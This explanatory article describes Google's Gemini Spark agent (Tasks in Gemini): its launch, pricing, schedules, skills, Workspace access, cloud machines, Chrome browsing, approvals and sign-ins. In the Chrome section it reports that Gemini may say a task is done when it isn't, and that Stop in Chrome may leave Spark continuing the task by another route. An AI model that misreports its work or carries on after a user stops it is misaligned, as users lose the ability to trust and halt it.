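# Gemini Spark, Google's always-on personal AI agent (now Tasks in Gemini)

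## What Gemini Spark is and how it became Tasks in Gemini

Gemini Spark is an AI agent that Google announced on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference. An agent uses tools to carry out a job in several steps, whereas a chatbot only answers. Spark is part of the Gemini app, Google's AI assistant, and works in a person's Gmail, Calendar, Docs and other services. It runs in Google's data centers, so it keeps working after the person closes their laptop or locks their phone.

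Both the name and the price have changed since then. Spark began as a beta for US subscribers to Google AI Ultra, the company's most expensive plan. In October 2026 Google started relabelling it "Task" in the app, and on 17 November it made the agent free in six countries under the name Tasks in Gemini. Early in December it added 184 more markets, none of them in Europe, as Simons reported in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (2026). (Google Tasks, the company's to-do list app, is a different product, and one that Spark can read and edit.)

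### How Spark differs from a chatbot

Spark can carry out a recurring task after being told once. *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), the Google post that introduced Spark, gives the example of checking a credit card statement each month for new or hidden subscription fees. To do this, the agent has to find the statement, read the charges, compare them with earlier ones and write up the difference, all without anyone opening the app. With a chatbot, the user would have to remember to upload the statement every month and ask which charges look new.

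A language model cannot do this alone, because it only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps track of its steps and feeds results back to it. For the card statement, the model might first output a request to search Gmail for a message from the bank. The harness runs the search and returns the message to the model, which might then output a request to open the attachment. This continues until the list of fees is ready. Spark uses the harness of Antigravity, Google's family of tools for software agents.

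All of this happens on a virtual machine, an isolated, software-defined computer that runs on a data-center server. At the launch, The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* reported that Spark had dedicated virtual machines on Google Cloud. In November, Europa Press' *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'* (2026) added that Google reserves the machine for one user's account. Because none of the work happens on the user's own devices, the monthly check can run at four in the morning with all of them switched off.

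Spark also needs access to the card statement. It can get this through connected apps, which are Google or outside services that the user has allowed Gemini to read from or act in. These connections are off by default, according to Google's November 2026 product page, *Meet Tasks in Gemini*. Someone who has not connected Gmail or Drive would have to upload the statement by hand, which loses most of the benefit. In May the outside services were Canva for design, OpenTable for restaurant bookings and Instacart for groceries. By November Google said there were more than 50.

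The last basic concept is the confirmation, a pause in which Spark asks the user to approve an action before taking it. Google wrote in May that Spark was "designed to ask you first" before high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending emails. In the card example, Spark would presumably need no approval to read the statement and list the fees, but would need it to send an email canceling a subscription. It is not always obvious which actions need approval. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolling out to Google AI Pro users in the US*, from July, the user must review edits to a shared document before Spark makes them, but Spark can change private items in Google Tasks in bulk without asking. The phrase "designed to", which Google was still using in November, describes an intention and is weaker than a guarantee.

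Spark differs from a chatbot less than Google's marketing suggests. Ordinary Gemini chat can also use connected apps, and for some users it could do so from the day of the I/O announcement. On its product page, Google says standard chatbots "wait for a prompt", while Tasks in Gemini can take "proactive action". But a person still has to give Spark the goal and, for recurring work, set the time or event that starts it. Spark adds persistence, in that it can work on one goal through many steps and start again by itself the next month.

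### Where Spark came from

In November 2025, six months before I/O, Google gave US subscribers to AI Ultra an experimental tool similar to Spark, called Gemini Agent. It could break a request into steps, use Gmail and Calendar, and act on live websites. Google promised that Gemini Agent, like Spark, would ask for confirmation before sending an email or buying anything. The Gemini Agent entry in Google's *Release Notes* (2026) for the Gemini app doesn't mention schedules or work that continues with the device off, the features Google emphasized when it presented Spark.

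A second forerunner came from Google Labs, which releases the company's experiments. Google's *Help boost your daily productivity with CC* (2025), published on 16 December, introduced CC, an agent that connected to a person's Gmail, Calendar and Drive and emailed them a "Your Day Ahead" briefing every morning. It could also draft emails, and users could reply to it with requests or things to remember. Adults in the US and Canada could join a waiting list, with priority for paying subscribers.

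CC led directly to Daily Brief, which Google announced alongside Spark in May and said was built on CC's success. Daily Brief collects urgent emails, calendar events and follow-ups into a morning digest in the Gemini app and suggests next steps. It only prepares this digest, while Spark takes on whatever job the user describes. Daily Brief was also cheaper from the start, since it was available to US subscribers on all of Google's paid AI plans, including AI Plus, the tier below Pro. Google did not say that Spark also grew out of CC, but users could already email CC as they would a colleague, and in May Google promised the same feature for Spark.

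Competition also mattered. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people ran on their own machines, had become popular before Google had a comparable product for sale. Gizmodo credited it with starting the craze for personal agents and saw Spark as one of the "walled-garden" products that large companies released in response. Users have to set up an agent that runs on their own computer, and it stops when the computer does. Google runs the machine for Spark and has connections to Gmail and Docs ready to switch on, but this means the work happens on Google's computers and under its terms.

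Several reporters thought this gave Google an advantage. Tom's Guide's *Google unveils Gemini Spark* argued that the company was well placed because it could put an agent into tools that millions of people already used. The Next Web similarly noted that rivals depend on outside integrations to reach the same data. The potential audience was large, since Google counted more than 900 million monthly users of the Gemini app in May. But the reporters made these judgements in launch week, when only Google's chosen testers were getting access, and they were assessing Google's distribution rather than how well the agent worked.

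### Access, from $100 a month to free

Google gave Spark to "trusted testers" in the week of the announcement and to US AI Ultra subscribers the week after. It had introduced a new $100-a-month version of Ultra the day it announced Spark, so that was the lowest price at which the public could try the agent. 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolls out to Google AI Ultra in the US* describes an agent that could reschedule meetings, create documents, spreadsheets and slide decks, search and draft emails, and rename or delete files. Spark had its own tab in the app, opposite "Chat", and a "Beta" label.

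Google expanded Spark abroad in two steps, according to its *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). On 17 June it began to offer Spark wherever the Gemini app was available, except in the UK, Switzerland, the European Economic Area, Japan, South Korea, India, Hong Kong, Canada, Australia and Nigeria. On 14 July it cut the exceptions to the European Economic Area, Nigeria, Switzerland and the UK, and opened Spark to Ultra subscribers in every language the app supports. By November, Australia, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, which had all been excluded in June, were five of the six countries where the agent was free.

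It is less clear when US subscribers to AI Pro got access. Pro costs $19.99 a month, a fifth of the price of the cheapest Ultra plan, so this change mattered most to most Americans. Google's Spark release notes give the date as 16 July, but in a post on X on 23 July, Google (2026) announced that the rollout to Pro subscribers in the US was only starting. Sharma (2026), in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*, wrote on 24 July that it began that day, and Thurrott (2026) wrote at the end of the month that it had begun a week earlier. More sources support the later date, including Google's own post. All of these reports would fit if a few accounts got Spark on 16 July and most got it a week later, but that is a guess.

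The release to Pro subscribers in more than 160 other countries began on 30 July and was also gradual. Google's Australian team told Pro subscribers there to expect the agent "over the next few weeks" in a 29 July post, *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026).

Google then began to drop the Spark name. On 12 October Li (2026) reported in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* that Google had put two buttons, "Chat" and "Task", above the box where users type, and that "Task" was Spark. Two days later Kerns (2026) reported in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier* that the change had reached the Android and iOS apps but not yet the web. The buttons in a test version from September had read "Chat" and "Assign", so Google seems to have settled on "Task" late. The redesign also merged task history with chat history. Users no longer went to a separate Spark section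 and instead switched between the chatbot and the agent on the home screen.

Accounts differ on when the product changed its name. In *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, Steele (2026) dates the change to October, while Europa Press reported it as part of the November announcement. Either date is defensible, because the October notice inside the app still contained the phrase "a new home for Spark", and by November Google was presenting the product as Tasks in Gemini.

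In November, Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president in charge of Google Labs and the Gemini app, announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026) that the agent was now free for users aged 18 or over in the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. It had cost $19.99 a month until then, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*. The price had fallen from $100 a month to nothing in just under six months. Google moved the agent to a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, at the same time. Newsroom America reported in *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) that the free release reached hundreds of millions of people, but that figure counts everyone who could use the agent, and far fewer may do so.

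The 184 markets Google added in December also have free access. According to Simons, Woodward attributed the expansion to new Gemini models. He said he hoped to bring the agent to Europe next but gave no date.

### What Google promised in May

Much of what Google described at I/O was not yet available. Its post described a "packed roadmap of features shipping over the summer", including the ability to text and email Spark, custom sub-agents and control of the user's own browser. Engadget's *Google's Gemini Spark is an agentic AI assistant* said to expect more features within weeks. PhoneArena's *Every Gemini update Google announced at I/O 2026* (2026) gave "later this summer" as the timing for browser control, and Android Authority gave "the coming months" for purchases.

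| Promise | Timing given in May | Delivery | Wait after 19 May | Source for delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in Canva, OpenTable and Instacart | The coming weeks | From 1 July | 6 weeks | Google |
| Spark in the Mac app | Summer | 30 June, for Ultra subscribers | 6 weeks | Google |
| Use of the user's own browser | Summer | 30 July, in the US | 10 weeks | Google's *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* |
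| Texting and emailing Spark | Summer | 17 November | 26 weeks | Steele |
| Purchases | The coming months | 17 November, in the US | 26 weeks | Europa Press |
| Custom sub-agents | Summer | No sign of a release by early December | – | – |

Google met its schedule for the Mac app, at least for subscribers to its expensive Ultra plan, but it is unclear how widely it released that version. According to Google's notes for the Gemini app, it is available to Ultra subscribers "in supported countries", but PPC Land (2026) reported that it was initially limited to those in the US.

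Google also met its schedule for the browser, connecting Spark on 30 July to auto browse, the Chrome feature that lets Gemini operate websites in the user's own browser. Some US subscribers had been able to use auto browse since January. Before the connection, Spark had worked on the web only through a remote browser in Google's cloud.

Spark could already add items to an online shopping cart in May, but it could not pay for them until November. Payments relied on AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol), Google's protocol for recording and checking what an agent has been authorised to buy.

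Texting and emailing look like the simplest abilities on the list, but they arrived about two months after the end of the summer. Some readers may have thought these features were already available, because The Next Web wrote in May that users could email Spark at a dedicated Gmail address, and put the idea in its headline. Google's post listed emailing among the abilities still to come.

The remaining feature is custom sub-agents, a term Google did not explain at I/O. It usually means smaller agents that a user sets up for a particular kind of work, so that the main agent can pass them part of a job. Google's release notes for Spark do not list them through mid-July. The November product page, which covers tasks, schedules, skills and connected apps at some length, does not mention them, and neither does Steele's account of the November release. On this evidence, custom sub-agents had not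 shipped by early December 2026.

Google may have dropped the idea, or it may have decided that skills cover the need. A skill is a reusable set of instructions that tells Spark how to do a kind of job, and a user can combine several in one request. Someone who wanted a specialist for expense reports can get some of the same benefit by writing a skill for them. But a skill only changes how Spark does the work and does not create a second agent that could take over part of the job.

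## How Spark runs a weekly inbox summary in Google's cloud

On its product page for Tasks in Gemini, Google advertises a job called the "Monday Brief". The user types a three-sentence request once. At 9:00 every Monday, Spark then summarizes the most important updates from the past week's email, writes a prioritized to-do list and blocks out time in the calendar for "deep work".

Google has documented how a job like this starts and what the user sees while it runs. It has published much less about the steps in between, so some of them have to be inferred from what Spark can do and how agents usually work.

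### Setting up the job

In Google's terms, the task is what the user wants, the schedule is when Spark should do it, and a skill is how Spark should do it. Here the task is the weekly summary and plan, the schedule is Monday at 9:00, and a skill is optional.

Google's July help page, *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, describes two ways to schedule the summary. The user can describe the job in a task's message thread and have Spark create the schedule, or fill in a form with a name, a time and the instructions. A "Run now" command starts the job immediately, so the user can check whether Spark picks the right emails before relying on it. People who don't know where to start can type "interview me", and Spark will help them set up their first tasks and skills.

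The user also has to connect Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Calendar, to Gemini. In July, Google also required them to leave on Keep Activity, the setting that saves their Gemini history.

### What starts it on Monday morning

Google starts the task at roughly 9:00. It warns that start times are approximate and that heavy traffic can delay a run. It has not said what triggers a run, but presumably a timer in its data centers passes the saved instructions to the harness.

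The schedule stays in the time zone where the user created it. If someone in New York sets up the Monday Brief and then flies to Tokyo in January, the brief will arrive at 11 p.m. on Monday in Tokyo. To change this, they have to ask Gemini to edit the schedule for the new time zone.

Google contradicts itself on whether the user's device has to be on. On its schedules page, Google says that Spark runs in the cloud and keeps working with the device off. But on the main help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, it says that schedules will not run "if your device is off". The schedules page is much more likely to be right for a job that needs only Gmail and Calendar. It matches everything else Google has published about Spark, and Google also warns on the main help page that a schedule may run while the user is offline and unable to stop it. The statement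 that schedules need the device may refer to jobs that use the person's own browser or Mac, which do need it.

Apart from weekly, a schedule can run once, hourly, daily, monthly or yearly, or when an event occurs. With a Gmail monitor, Spark starts when an email matching a filter arrives. In Google's example, the user's manager sends an email containing an action item, and Spark helps with the item and drafts a reply. With a topic monitor, Spark follows news, finance, sports or local events and might, for instance, send an email whenever someone announces a new food popup in the user's city. The set-up form doesn't cover monitors, so the user has to create them by conversation.

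Google improved topic monitoring at the end of June, but it still advised against using monitors for anything urgent, such as buying tickets the moment they go on sale. A Gmail monitor is also unsuitable for someone who has to react to a client within minutes.

### How Spark chooses a skill

The Monday Brief works without a skill because the request already explains what to do. A skill is useful when the user has standing preferences, such as limiting the list to ten items, putting school matters first and ignoring newsletters. The user can write these down once and reuse them in other jobs.

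A skill is mostly text. Users can write one in the app, ask Gemini to create one, or upload skill.md, a plain-text file with simple markup. They can also attach documents for Spark to consult each time it uses the skill. Google supplies ready-made skills too, including one that prepares the user for meetings and one that imitates their writing style.

The user can name a skill by typing a slash in the July version or an @ sign in the November one. Otherwise, Spark can choose a skill automatically when one seems relevant. Google has not explained how Spark makes the match. It probably uses a common method in which the harness gives the model the name and a short description of each skill, then loads the full instructions only for the one the model picks. This saves computing, but the model can easily miss a skill with a vague description. For a job that runs unattended every week, it seems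 safer to name the skill in the schedule, which Google allows.

Skills are also replacing Gems, the custom assistants that Gemini users set up with their own instructions. Unlike Gems, skills work inside the current conversation. Google brought skills to ordinary Gemini chat on 30 September, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Spark Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Google's announcements. Google planned to start removing Gems from personal accounts in November, from business and nonprofit accounts in March 2027 and from education accounts in June 2027. It said existing Gems would automatically become skills. A Gem built to summarize email should therefore work in the Monday Brief without being rewritten, though Google doesn't give this example.

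### From the inbox to the calendar

Google says Spark uses the Antigravity harness, but the name "Antigravity" is ambiguous. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out in May that it referred to a desktop app, a command-line tool, a kit for developers and a code editor. He guessed that Spark might run on the same program as the command-line tool. Google's statement does imply that Spark shares some of its underlying software with agents that write code.

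Google documents each ability that the Monday Brief needs: searching and summarizing email, checking the calendar, finding open slots and creating events. It does not document the order in which Spark uses them. The following sequence is an inference:

1. The harness sends the model the user's instructions, the date, any skill and a list of the available tools.
2. The model writes a plan and requests a Gmail search for the past seven days.
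3. The harness runs the search and returns the results. The model requests the full text of the messages that look important.
4. The model requests the coming week's calendar and looks for gaps.
5. The model writes the recap and the to-do list, then requests new calendar events for the deep-work blocks.
6. The harness creates the events and records the job as finished.

The hardest part is probably deciding which emails matter. An email with the subject "Quick question" may contain the only deadline of the week, and Spark has to find it among receipts and newsletters. Google doesn't explain how Spark ranks emails. Spark can draw on Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini use information from a person's Google apps, which might help it rank a message from a child's school above one from a shop.

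Google announced on 13 July that Spark could retrieve and review several sources in parallel for complex tasks, but it has not said whether a job as small as the Monday Brief counts as complex. If the summary requires Gmail, Calendar and five Drive documents, and each takes ten seconds to read, reading them one after another would take 70 seconds, while reading them in parallel might take little more than ten. Spark would still have to read the calendar before adding any calendar blocks, because it needs to find free slots.

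The run may also pause before the last step. Google's help page lists "modifying your data" among the actions that Spark is designed to confirm with the user first, but it doesn't specify whether adding an event to one's own calendar counts. If it does, Spark might finish the summary but add nothing to the calendar until the user confirms.

The connection to Workspace allows much more than this job requires. Google's help page, as it stood in August, listed these actions:

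| Service | Finding and reading | Creating and changing |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Search threads, summarize conversations | Write drafts, reply, forward, apply labels |
| Calendar | Check the schedule, suggest times that suit everyone | Create, move and cancel events, change locations, answer invitations |
| Docs | Read documents and comments | Create and edit documents, add images |
| Sheets | Read spreadsheets and comments | Create, format and edit spreadsheets, including tables and formulas |
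| Slides | Read presentations and comments | Create presentations, edit, add and remove slides, add images |
| Drive | Search for files, read their contents and details, view recent documents | Rename and delete files |

Google added the ability to edit existing spreadsheets, presentations and shared files on 14 July, well after Spark's launch. Spark can also find and create notes in Google Keep.

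Google's list includes no general undo command. To reverse a change, the user follows a link in Spark's message and corrects it by hand in the relevant service. This is easy enough for two unwanted calendar blocks but would be tedious for 200 renamed files.

### What the user sees

While the job runs, the user can open a work panel beside the task's thread. It shows the steps Spark has completed, the one it is working on and those it still plans to do. For the Monday Brief, these might be "Review last week's email", "Write to-do list" and "Schedule deep work", although Google has not published the panel for this example. The panel also lists the files Spark has read or changed and the task's schedules, which the user can pause there.

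Google mentions files in this list but not emails. If the panel leaves emails out, a user can see that Spark finished reviewing the inbox but not whether it opened a particular message. The simplest fix may be to ask in the original request for a link to the email behind each to-do item.

Google says it will notify the user when the results are ready. Since July these notifications have given more detail when Spark needs an answer, and Spark doesn't send one to the phone if the user already has the task open on the web. The recap and to-do list presumably appear in the task's thread, and the deep-work blocks in Google Calendar. The user can change the job by writing in the same thread, for instance to ask for shorter blocks next week.

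### Starting a job by email, text or voice

Since 17 November, people in the US have also been able to start tasks without opening the Gemini app, by forwarding an email to Gemini from Gmail, Apple Mail or Outlook. Google suggests forwarding a batch of school emails so that Spark can add the dates to the calendar and look for conflicts. Spark replies only to the person who forwarded the message, even if the original had many recipients, and includes a link for reviewing the results.

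Users can text Gemini through Google Messages or iMessage after verifying a US phone number once. A parent could text Gemini a photo of a school flyer to get the dates into the calendar. If plans change while Spark is working, the user can reply to the text to change the job without restarting it. Google also offers "scheduled check-ins" by text, so the Monday Brief could probably arrive this way, though Google doesn't give it as an example. Both email and text started in English only, for adults with personal Google accounts.

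A third way to give Spark a task is by voice. *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* (Joshi, 2026) announced in August that Spark was coming to Gemini Live, the app's voice mode.

### Which model does the work

Spark started on Gemini 3.5 Flash, as Google confirmed in May in an FAQ that Willison quoted. On 21 July Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash as a menu option for everyone who used the Gemini app, but it did not say that Spark had moved to the new model. Releasebot's entry that day credits the release to "Gemini Spark", but this is weak evidence because the site files news about the whole Gemini app under that name, including the launch of a Windows app. Google may well have upgraded Spark in July, but these notes don't establish it.

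The November move to Gemini 4 Hydrogen is better documented. らぼまる's *Google、Gemini 4 Hydrogenを無料展開 複雑タスク対応* (2026), a Japanese news item that reproduces passages from Google's announcement, quotes Google naming Hydrogen as the model for the free release. Technopolis News' *Google widens Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model* (2026) reports the same.

Hydrogen was less than a week old at the time. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it on 12 November as Google's "daily driver for agentic workflows", fast and cheap to run. *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google ranks it below Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, which it reserves for deeper reasoning and longer jobs. Hydrogen seems a sensible choice for an agent that is free to use, because one job can require many model calls and Google pays for all of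 them.

It is unclear whether paying subscribers' scheduled tasks, such as a Monday Brief, run on Argon or Hydrogen. Google gave Pro and Ultra subscribers access to Argon in the Gemini app on 13 October and promoted it for taking complex tasks "from start to finish", but didn't say that it runs their scheduled tasks. Google's November statement about Hydrogen covers the free release.

The best-known scores for Spark's model are from May, for 3.5 Flash. In *Everything Google Cloud customers need to know coming out of Google I/O*, Kurian (2026) reported 76.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 83.6% on MCP Atlas. Terminal-Bench has a model do jobs by typing commands on a computer, such as repairing a program or configuring a server, and checks whether the result works. MCP Atlas tests whether a model can find the right tools from a range of real services and use them correctly, often several in a row.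 The services are connected through MCP, an open standard that gives AI systems access to outside data and functions.

MCP Atlas is closer to the Monday Brief, which depends on using Gmail and Calendar correctly and in a sensible order. On this benchmark, 3.5 Flash scored 83.6%, failing about one test job in six. Spark's failure rate on weekly summaries may differ, because the test jobs were different and Google did not run them through Spark. The scores are also out of date as a guide to what the agent can do on Hydrogen.

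### When the summary doesn't run

A user can have up to 15 tasks running at once. Suppose someone has 11 tasks in progress at 8:50 on Monday, and four more scheduled tasks start at 8:55, bringing the total to 15. The Monday Brief will not run unless at least one of them finishes by 9:00.

Google writes that a schedule "will not run" in this situation, but "might be delayed" in heavy traffic. It doesn't mention a queue or a retry, so the user will probably have to start the job manually with "Run now" or wait another week.

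Few people will reach the limit of 15 running tasks by accident, but schedules make it easier. Google allows 50 active schedules, and many people would set theirs for the start of the working day. If someone sets 20 for 9:00, at least five will fail to run unless others finish first. Spreading them over an hour would avoid this. Google doesn't say whether a task counts as running while it waits for the user's approval. If it does, a few unanswered requests from the weekend could leave room for fewer tasks on Monday morning.

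The other limit is on computing, and how much of the allowance a job uses depends on its complexity. A scheduled job will not run if the user has reached the limit when it is due, so a long research job on Sunday night could stop Monday's summary from running. Google says that Gemini warns users when they are close to the limit, but a user who is asleep could miss the warning.

The more email Spark has to summarize, the more work the model does. Models process text in tokens, pieces that average somewhat less than an English word. If the week brought 200 emails of 500 tokens each, Spark would have to read 100,000 tokens. Rojas gives Hydrogen's price for developers as $1.50 per million tokens, so reading the emails once would cost a developer about 15 cents. Reading 20 such emails would cost less than two cents. An agent may also send the same text back to the model at several steps, which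 adds to the cost unless the system can reuse earlier work. Google's own costs are not public, and it doesn't state the allowance in tokens.

Free users almost certainly have a smaller computing allowance than subscribers, because Google says limits increase with higher subscriptions, but its November product page gives no figures for free accounts. The limits of 15 tasks and 50 schedules come from help pages written when Spark required a subscription, and they may or may not apply to free accounts. That uncertainty is unlikely to matter much for most free users, who would probably use up their computing allowance before they had 15 tasks running.

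When people lose access because they cancel a subscription, Google keeps their schedules but pauses them, and turns off their skills. Tasks already running finish normally.

### Which machine does the work

Google's descriptions of the computers behind Spark don't fully agree. The Next Web called the virtual machines "dedicated", and Europa Press wrote of one reserved for each account. But on launch day, Kurian told companies that every task runs on a "fresh, strictly isolated, ephemeral VM", a machine that exists only for that task. Google writes on its consumer help page that Spark saves data on a remote computer "for future sessions".

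The consumer descriptions are compatible, since a machine can belong to one user and also keep that user's files. They also fit the passage らぼまる quotes from Google's November announcement, where Google promises "hardware-isolated virtual machines" to protect private data but doesn't say how long they last.

The temporary machines are harder to account for. Perhaps Google discards the machine after each task but keeps its files elsewhere and attaches them to the next one. Agent Compute Engine, which Google announced in October, could do something like this. It runs agents on microVMs, which are small virtual machines. Google engineers Venkatapathy and Jnagal (2026) wrote in *Agent Compute Engine deep dive* that the company built it because conventional cloud computing was not designed for "hundreds of millions" of agents. Each session gets its own microVM and disk, according to Le Fil IA's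 *Google Cloud lance Agent Compute Engine* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Cloud Plans Preview of Isolated Agent Compute Engine* (2026) reported that the service can also suspend an idle machine and restore it later, so the machine could seem to a user to be always there.

However, both reports say that the service already runs Gemini's agent for work, and neither mentions the consumer version of Spark. Kurian also said that temporary machines help ensure that data "never overlaps between sessions". That can't describe a product that saves files from one session for the next, unless he meant sessions belonging to different people. The simplest explanation is that Google set up the company and consumer versions differently, but it has not confirmed this.

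Agent Compute Engine also separates an agent's "brain" from its "hands", terms that Le Fil IA's *Google présente Agent Compute Engine pour exécuter des agents IA* (2026) attributes to the two engineers. The brain is the harness, which calls the model and runs outside the virtual machine. The hands are the virtual machine, which carries out only the commands the harness sends. If consumer Spark works the same way, most of the Monday Brief may not involve the user's virtual machine. The harness could request the emails and create the calendar events directly, and would need the machine only to run code or handle files, for example to turn a spreadsheet attachment into a chart.

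In that case, the weekly summary might leave nothing on the remote computer. A user who isn't sure can use Spark's settings to delete any saved data. Turning Spark off also deletes this data, but the task threads, including any summaries in them, and the files Spark has created remain.

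## How Spark books a viewing in a browser and sorts files on a Mac

The Monday Brief needs only Gmail and Calendar, which Spark can reach from Google's data centers. Other jobs depend on things like an account at a rental website or a folder on a laptop. When Google connected Spark to Chrome on 30 July, it suggested having the agent schedule viewings for apartments the user had saved. A month earlier, *Gemini Spark updates* had suggested having it build a budget spreadsheet from invoices stored on a Mac. Spark can do much of this work only while the user's computer is on.

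### Two browsers for one apartment search

Suppose someone has saved four apartments on two rental websites and wants to view them all on Saturday. Spark must be signed in to each site to find the saved apartments, and whether it is signed in depends on which browser it uses.

Spark's remote browser runs in Google's cloud and is separate from the user's own, so it presumably starts with none of their logins. Spark can also use auto browse to operate the user's own Chrome on a desktop or laptop. When auto browse launched in January, 9to5Google (2026) reported that the scrolling, clicking and typing happen on the user's device but rely on a model in the cloud. Gemini works in a new tab with a glow around it, and the user can visit other sites in the meantime.

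Google describes these differences on its help pages:

| | The user's own Chrome | Remote browser |
|---|---|---|
| Does the computer have to stay on? | Yes, with Chrome running | No |
| Which logins can Spark use? | All sites where the user is signed in, plus saved passwords with permission | Sites where the user has signed in through the remote browser |
| What happens at a sign-in page? | Spark can use a saved password if the user allows it | The task stops until the user signs in |
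| Where are the sign-in cookies? | In Chrome on the user's computer | In Google's cloud, for later sessions |

The user's own Chrome suits the apartment job better because the user is probably already signed in to both rental sites there. The remote browser is fine for pages that anyone can see, such as a landlord's public list of vacancies.

Google doesn't explain how Spark chooses when both browsers are available. It says Spark might switch to the remote browser if the user's device is unavailable or is turned off before the task is finished. If the user shuts the laptop after Spark has booked two of the four viewings, Spark may carry on in the cloud, but the user would probably have to sign in to the rental site again before Spark could book the last two. Google doesn't say whether Spark returns to Chrome once the laptop is back on.

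Spark may be able to book some viewings without a browser. At the end of June, Google announced a connected app for Zillow Rentals that can reserve apartment tours. Spark can still use Zillow's website if the user hasn't connected that app. Google warns that Gemini in Chrome can use a broad range of sites even when the related apps aren't connected.

### What the user has to approve

The first time Spark needs the web on a computer, Chrome asks the user for permission to connect to Spark. After that, Spark asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing. In this step, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini presents a plan, and the user checks it and clicks "Start Task". The plan's list of websites is worth reading because Gemini chooses them and may give them personal information such as a name and phone number.

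Gemini is designed to ask before it submits a web form or schedules an event. It may leave some steps to the user, including creating an account and accepting terms of service. When Google launched the Chrome connection, it said Spark would also leave payments to the user.

Booking four viewings might require ten approvals on the first run: one to connect Chrome, one to start the task, four to submit the request forms and four to add the viewings to the calendar. Google doesn't say whether Spark groups these approvals. If Spark asks for each one separately, the user has to stay near the computer for the whole job, although Spark still does the tedious work of finding free times and filling in the forms.

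The need for confirmation before browsing also limits what Spark can do unattended. If Spark is scheduled to look for new apartments at 3 a.m., it may do nothing until the user wakes up and approves the browsing. Google doesn't say whether one approval covers later runs of the same schedule.

Approving each step doesn't guarantee a correct result. Google says Gemini can make mistakes in Chrome, such as clicking the wrong button or reporting a task as done when it isn't. Google also tells users that they are responsible for Gemini's actions, including its mistakes. It would be sensible to look for a confirmation email from each landlord before crossing town on Saturday.

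Auto browse has a daily limit of 20 requests on the Pro plan and 200 on Ultra. Google doesn't say whether browsing that Spark starts counts towards this limit. If it does, putting all four viewings into one request would use less of the limit than making four separate requests.

### Saved passwords and other ways to sign in

If a rental site has logged the user out, Gemini can sign in again using Google Password Manager, provided the user has already allowed it to. Google says the password manager does not share passwords with Gemini. Presumably Chrome fills in the password itself, and the model only needs confirmation that the sign-in worked.

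Users can withdraw the permission for any site. In Chrome, they open the settings in Google Password Manager and find the list headed "Gemini can sign in for you".

Once Chrome is signed in to the rental site, Spark can potentially read the user's messages to landlords or change their profile, even if Gemini never sees the password. Spark also has access to every other site where the user is signed in, although Google says it restricts Spark to the sites relevant to the task.

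Users originally had to take over the remote browser and type their password to sign in to a site. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, a later version of the main help page, Spark can instead use "Sign in with Google" if the site supports it and the user confirms. This option logs people in with their Google account instead of a separate password. On other sites, the user still has to take over.

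Google doesn't specify which of the two browsers this applies to, and the same page still states that a task in the remote browser stops when a site asks for a sign-in. "Sign in with Google" is most likely an exception to that older rule, since it would be most useful in a browser that starts without any logins.

商傳媒's *Google日常AI代理更名Tasks 即日起開放免費使用* (2026), a Taiwanese news item from November based on coverage in The Verge, lists signing in to supported accounts through Google Password Manager among the abilities of Tasks in Gemini. It doesn't specify the browser, so this may be only what Chrome has allowed since July. If the remote browser can now use saved passwords too, Spark could book the viewings with the laptop closed, and the user's own Chrome would lose its main advantage.

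Whichever browser Spark is using, Google tells people to take control of it and enter passwords or payment details on the web page, not in the task thread.

### Taking control, and what Stop does

The user can take control at any time. In Chrome, they click "Take over task" on the tab Gemini is using, complete the step and then click "Resume" or "Give back task". To take over the remote browser, which runs in Google's cloud, they open the task's work panel, click "Remote browser" under "Skills & apps" and then click "Take over task". They click "Go back to Gemini" to return control.

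This is useful when one step is more sensitive than the rest. For example, if a landlord's form asks for the applicant's income, the user can fill in that field themselves and let Spark continue with the other apartments.

There are two Stop buttons. The one in Chrome's Gemini side panel stops the browsing. Google says Gemini then "tries to figure out the next steps" and may move to the remote browser, use a different tool or abandon the task. The Stop button in Spark's text box cancels the whole task.

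Pressing Stop in Chrome may not end the task, because Chrome is only one of Spark's tools and Spark can switch to another. Switching is helpful when a website crashes, but less so when the user meant to stop Spark. For example, if the user presses Stop in Chrome because Spark is about to request a viewing on the wrong day, Spark might open the same listing in the remote browser and try again. To prevent this, the user has to press Stop in Spark's text box. Neither button withdraws a form that Spark has already submitted.

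The user can also permanently turn off "Let Gemini browse for you" under "AI innovations" in Chrome's settings. Google describes this as a setting for one device, so the remote browser presumably stays available.

### The sign-ins that the remote browser keeps

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a browser, often to recognize someone who has already signed in. The remote browser saves its cookies for future sessions. If the user signs in to a rental site there on Monday, Spark may be able to use the account again on Thursday without asking.

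The remote browser starts without any logins but can therefore collect them over time. Someone who has logged Spark in to a rental site, an airline and a doctor's booking system may have three working logins stored in Google's cloud. Google may delete this data automatically to protect the user's privacy, but it doesn't say when.

To delete the saved browser data by hand, the user goes to gemini.google.com on a computer, opens "Settings & help" and then the Gemini Spark settings, and clicks "Delete" under "Delete remote browser data". These labels predate the name change. This deletes all the data at once, so the user will have to sign in again everywhere. Turning Spark off also deletes the data.

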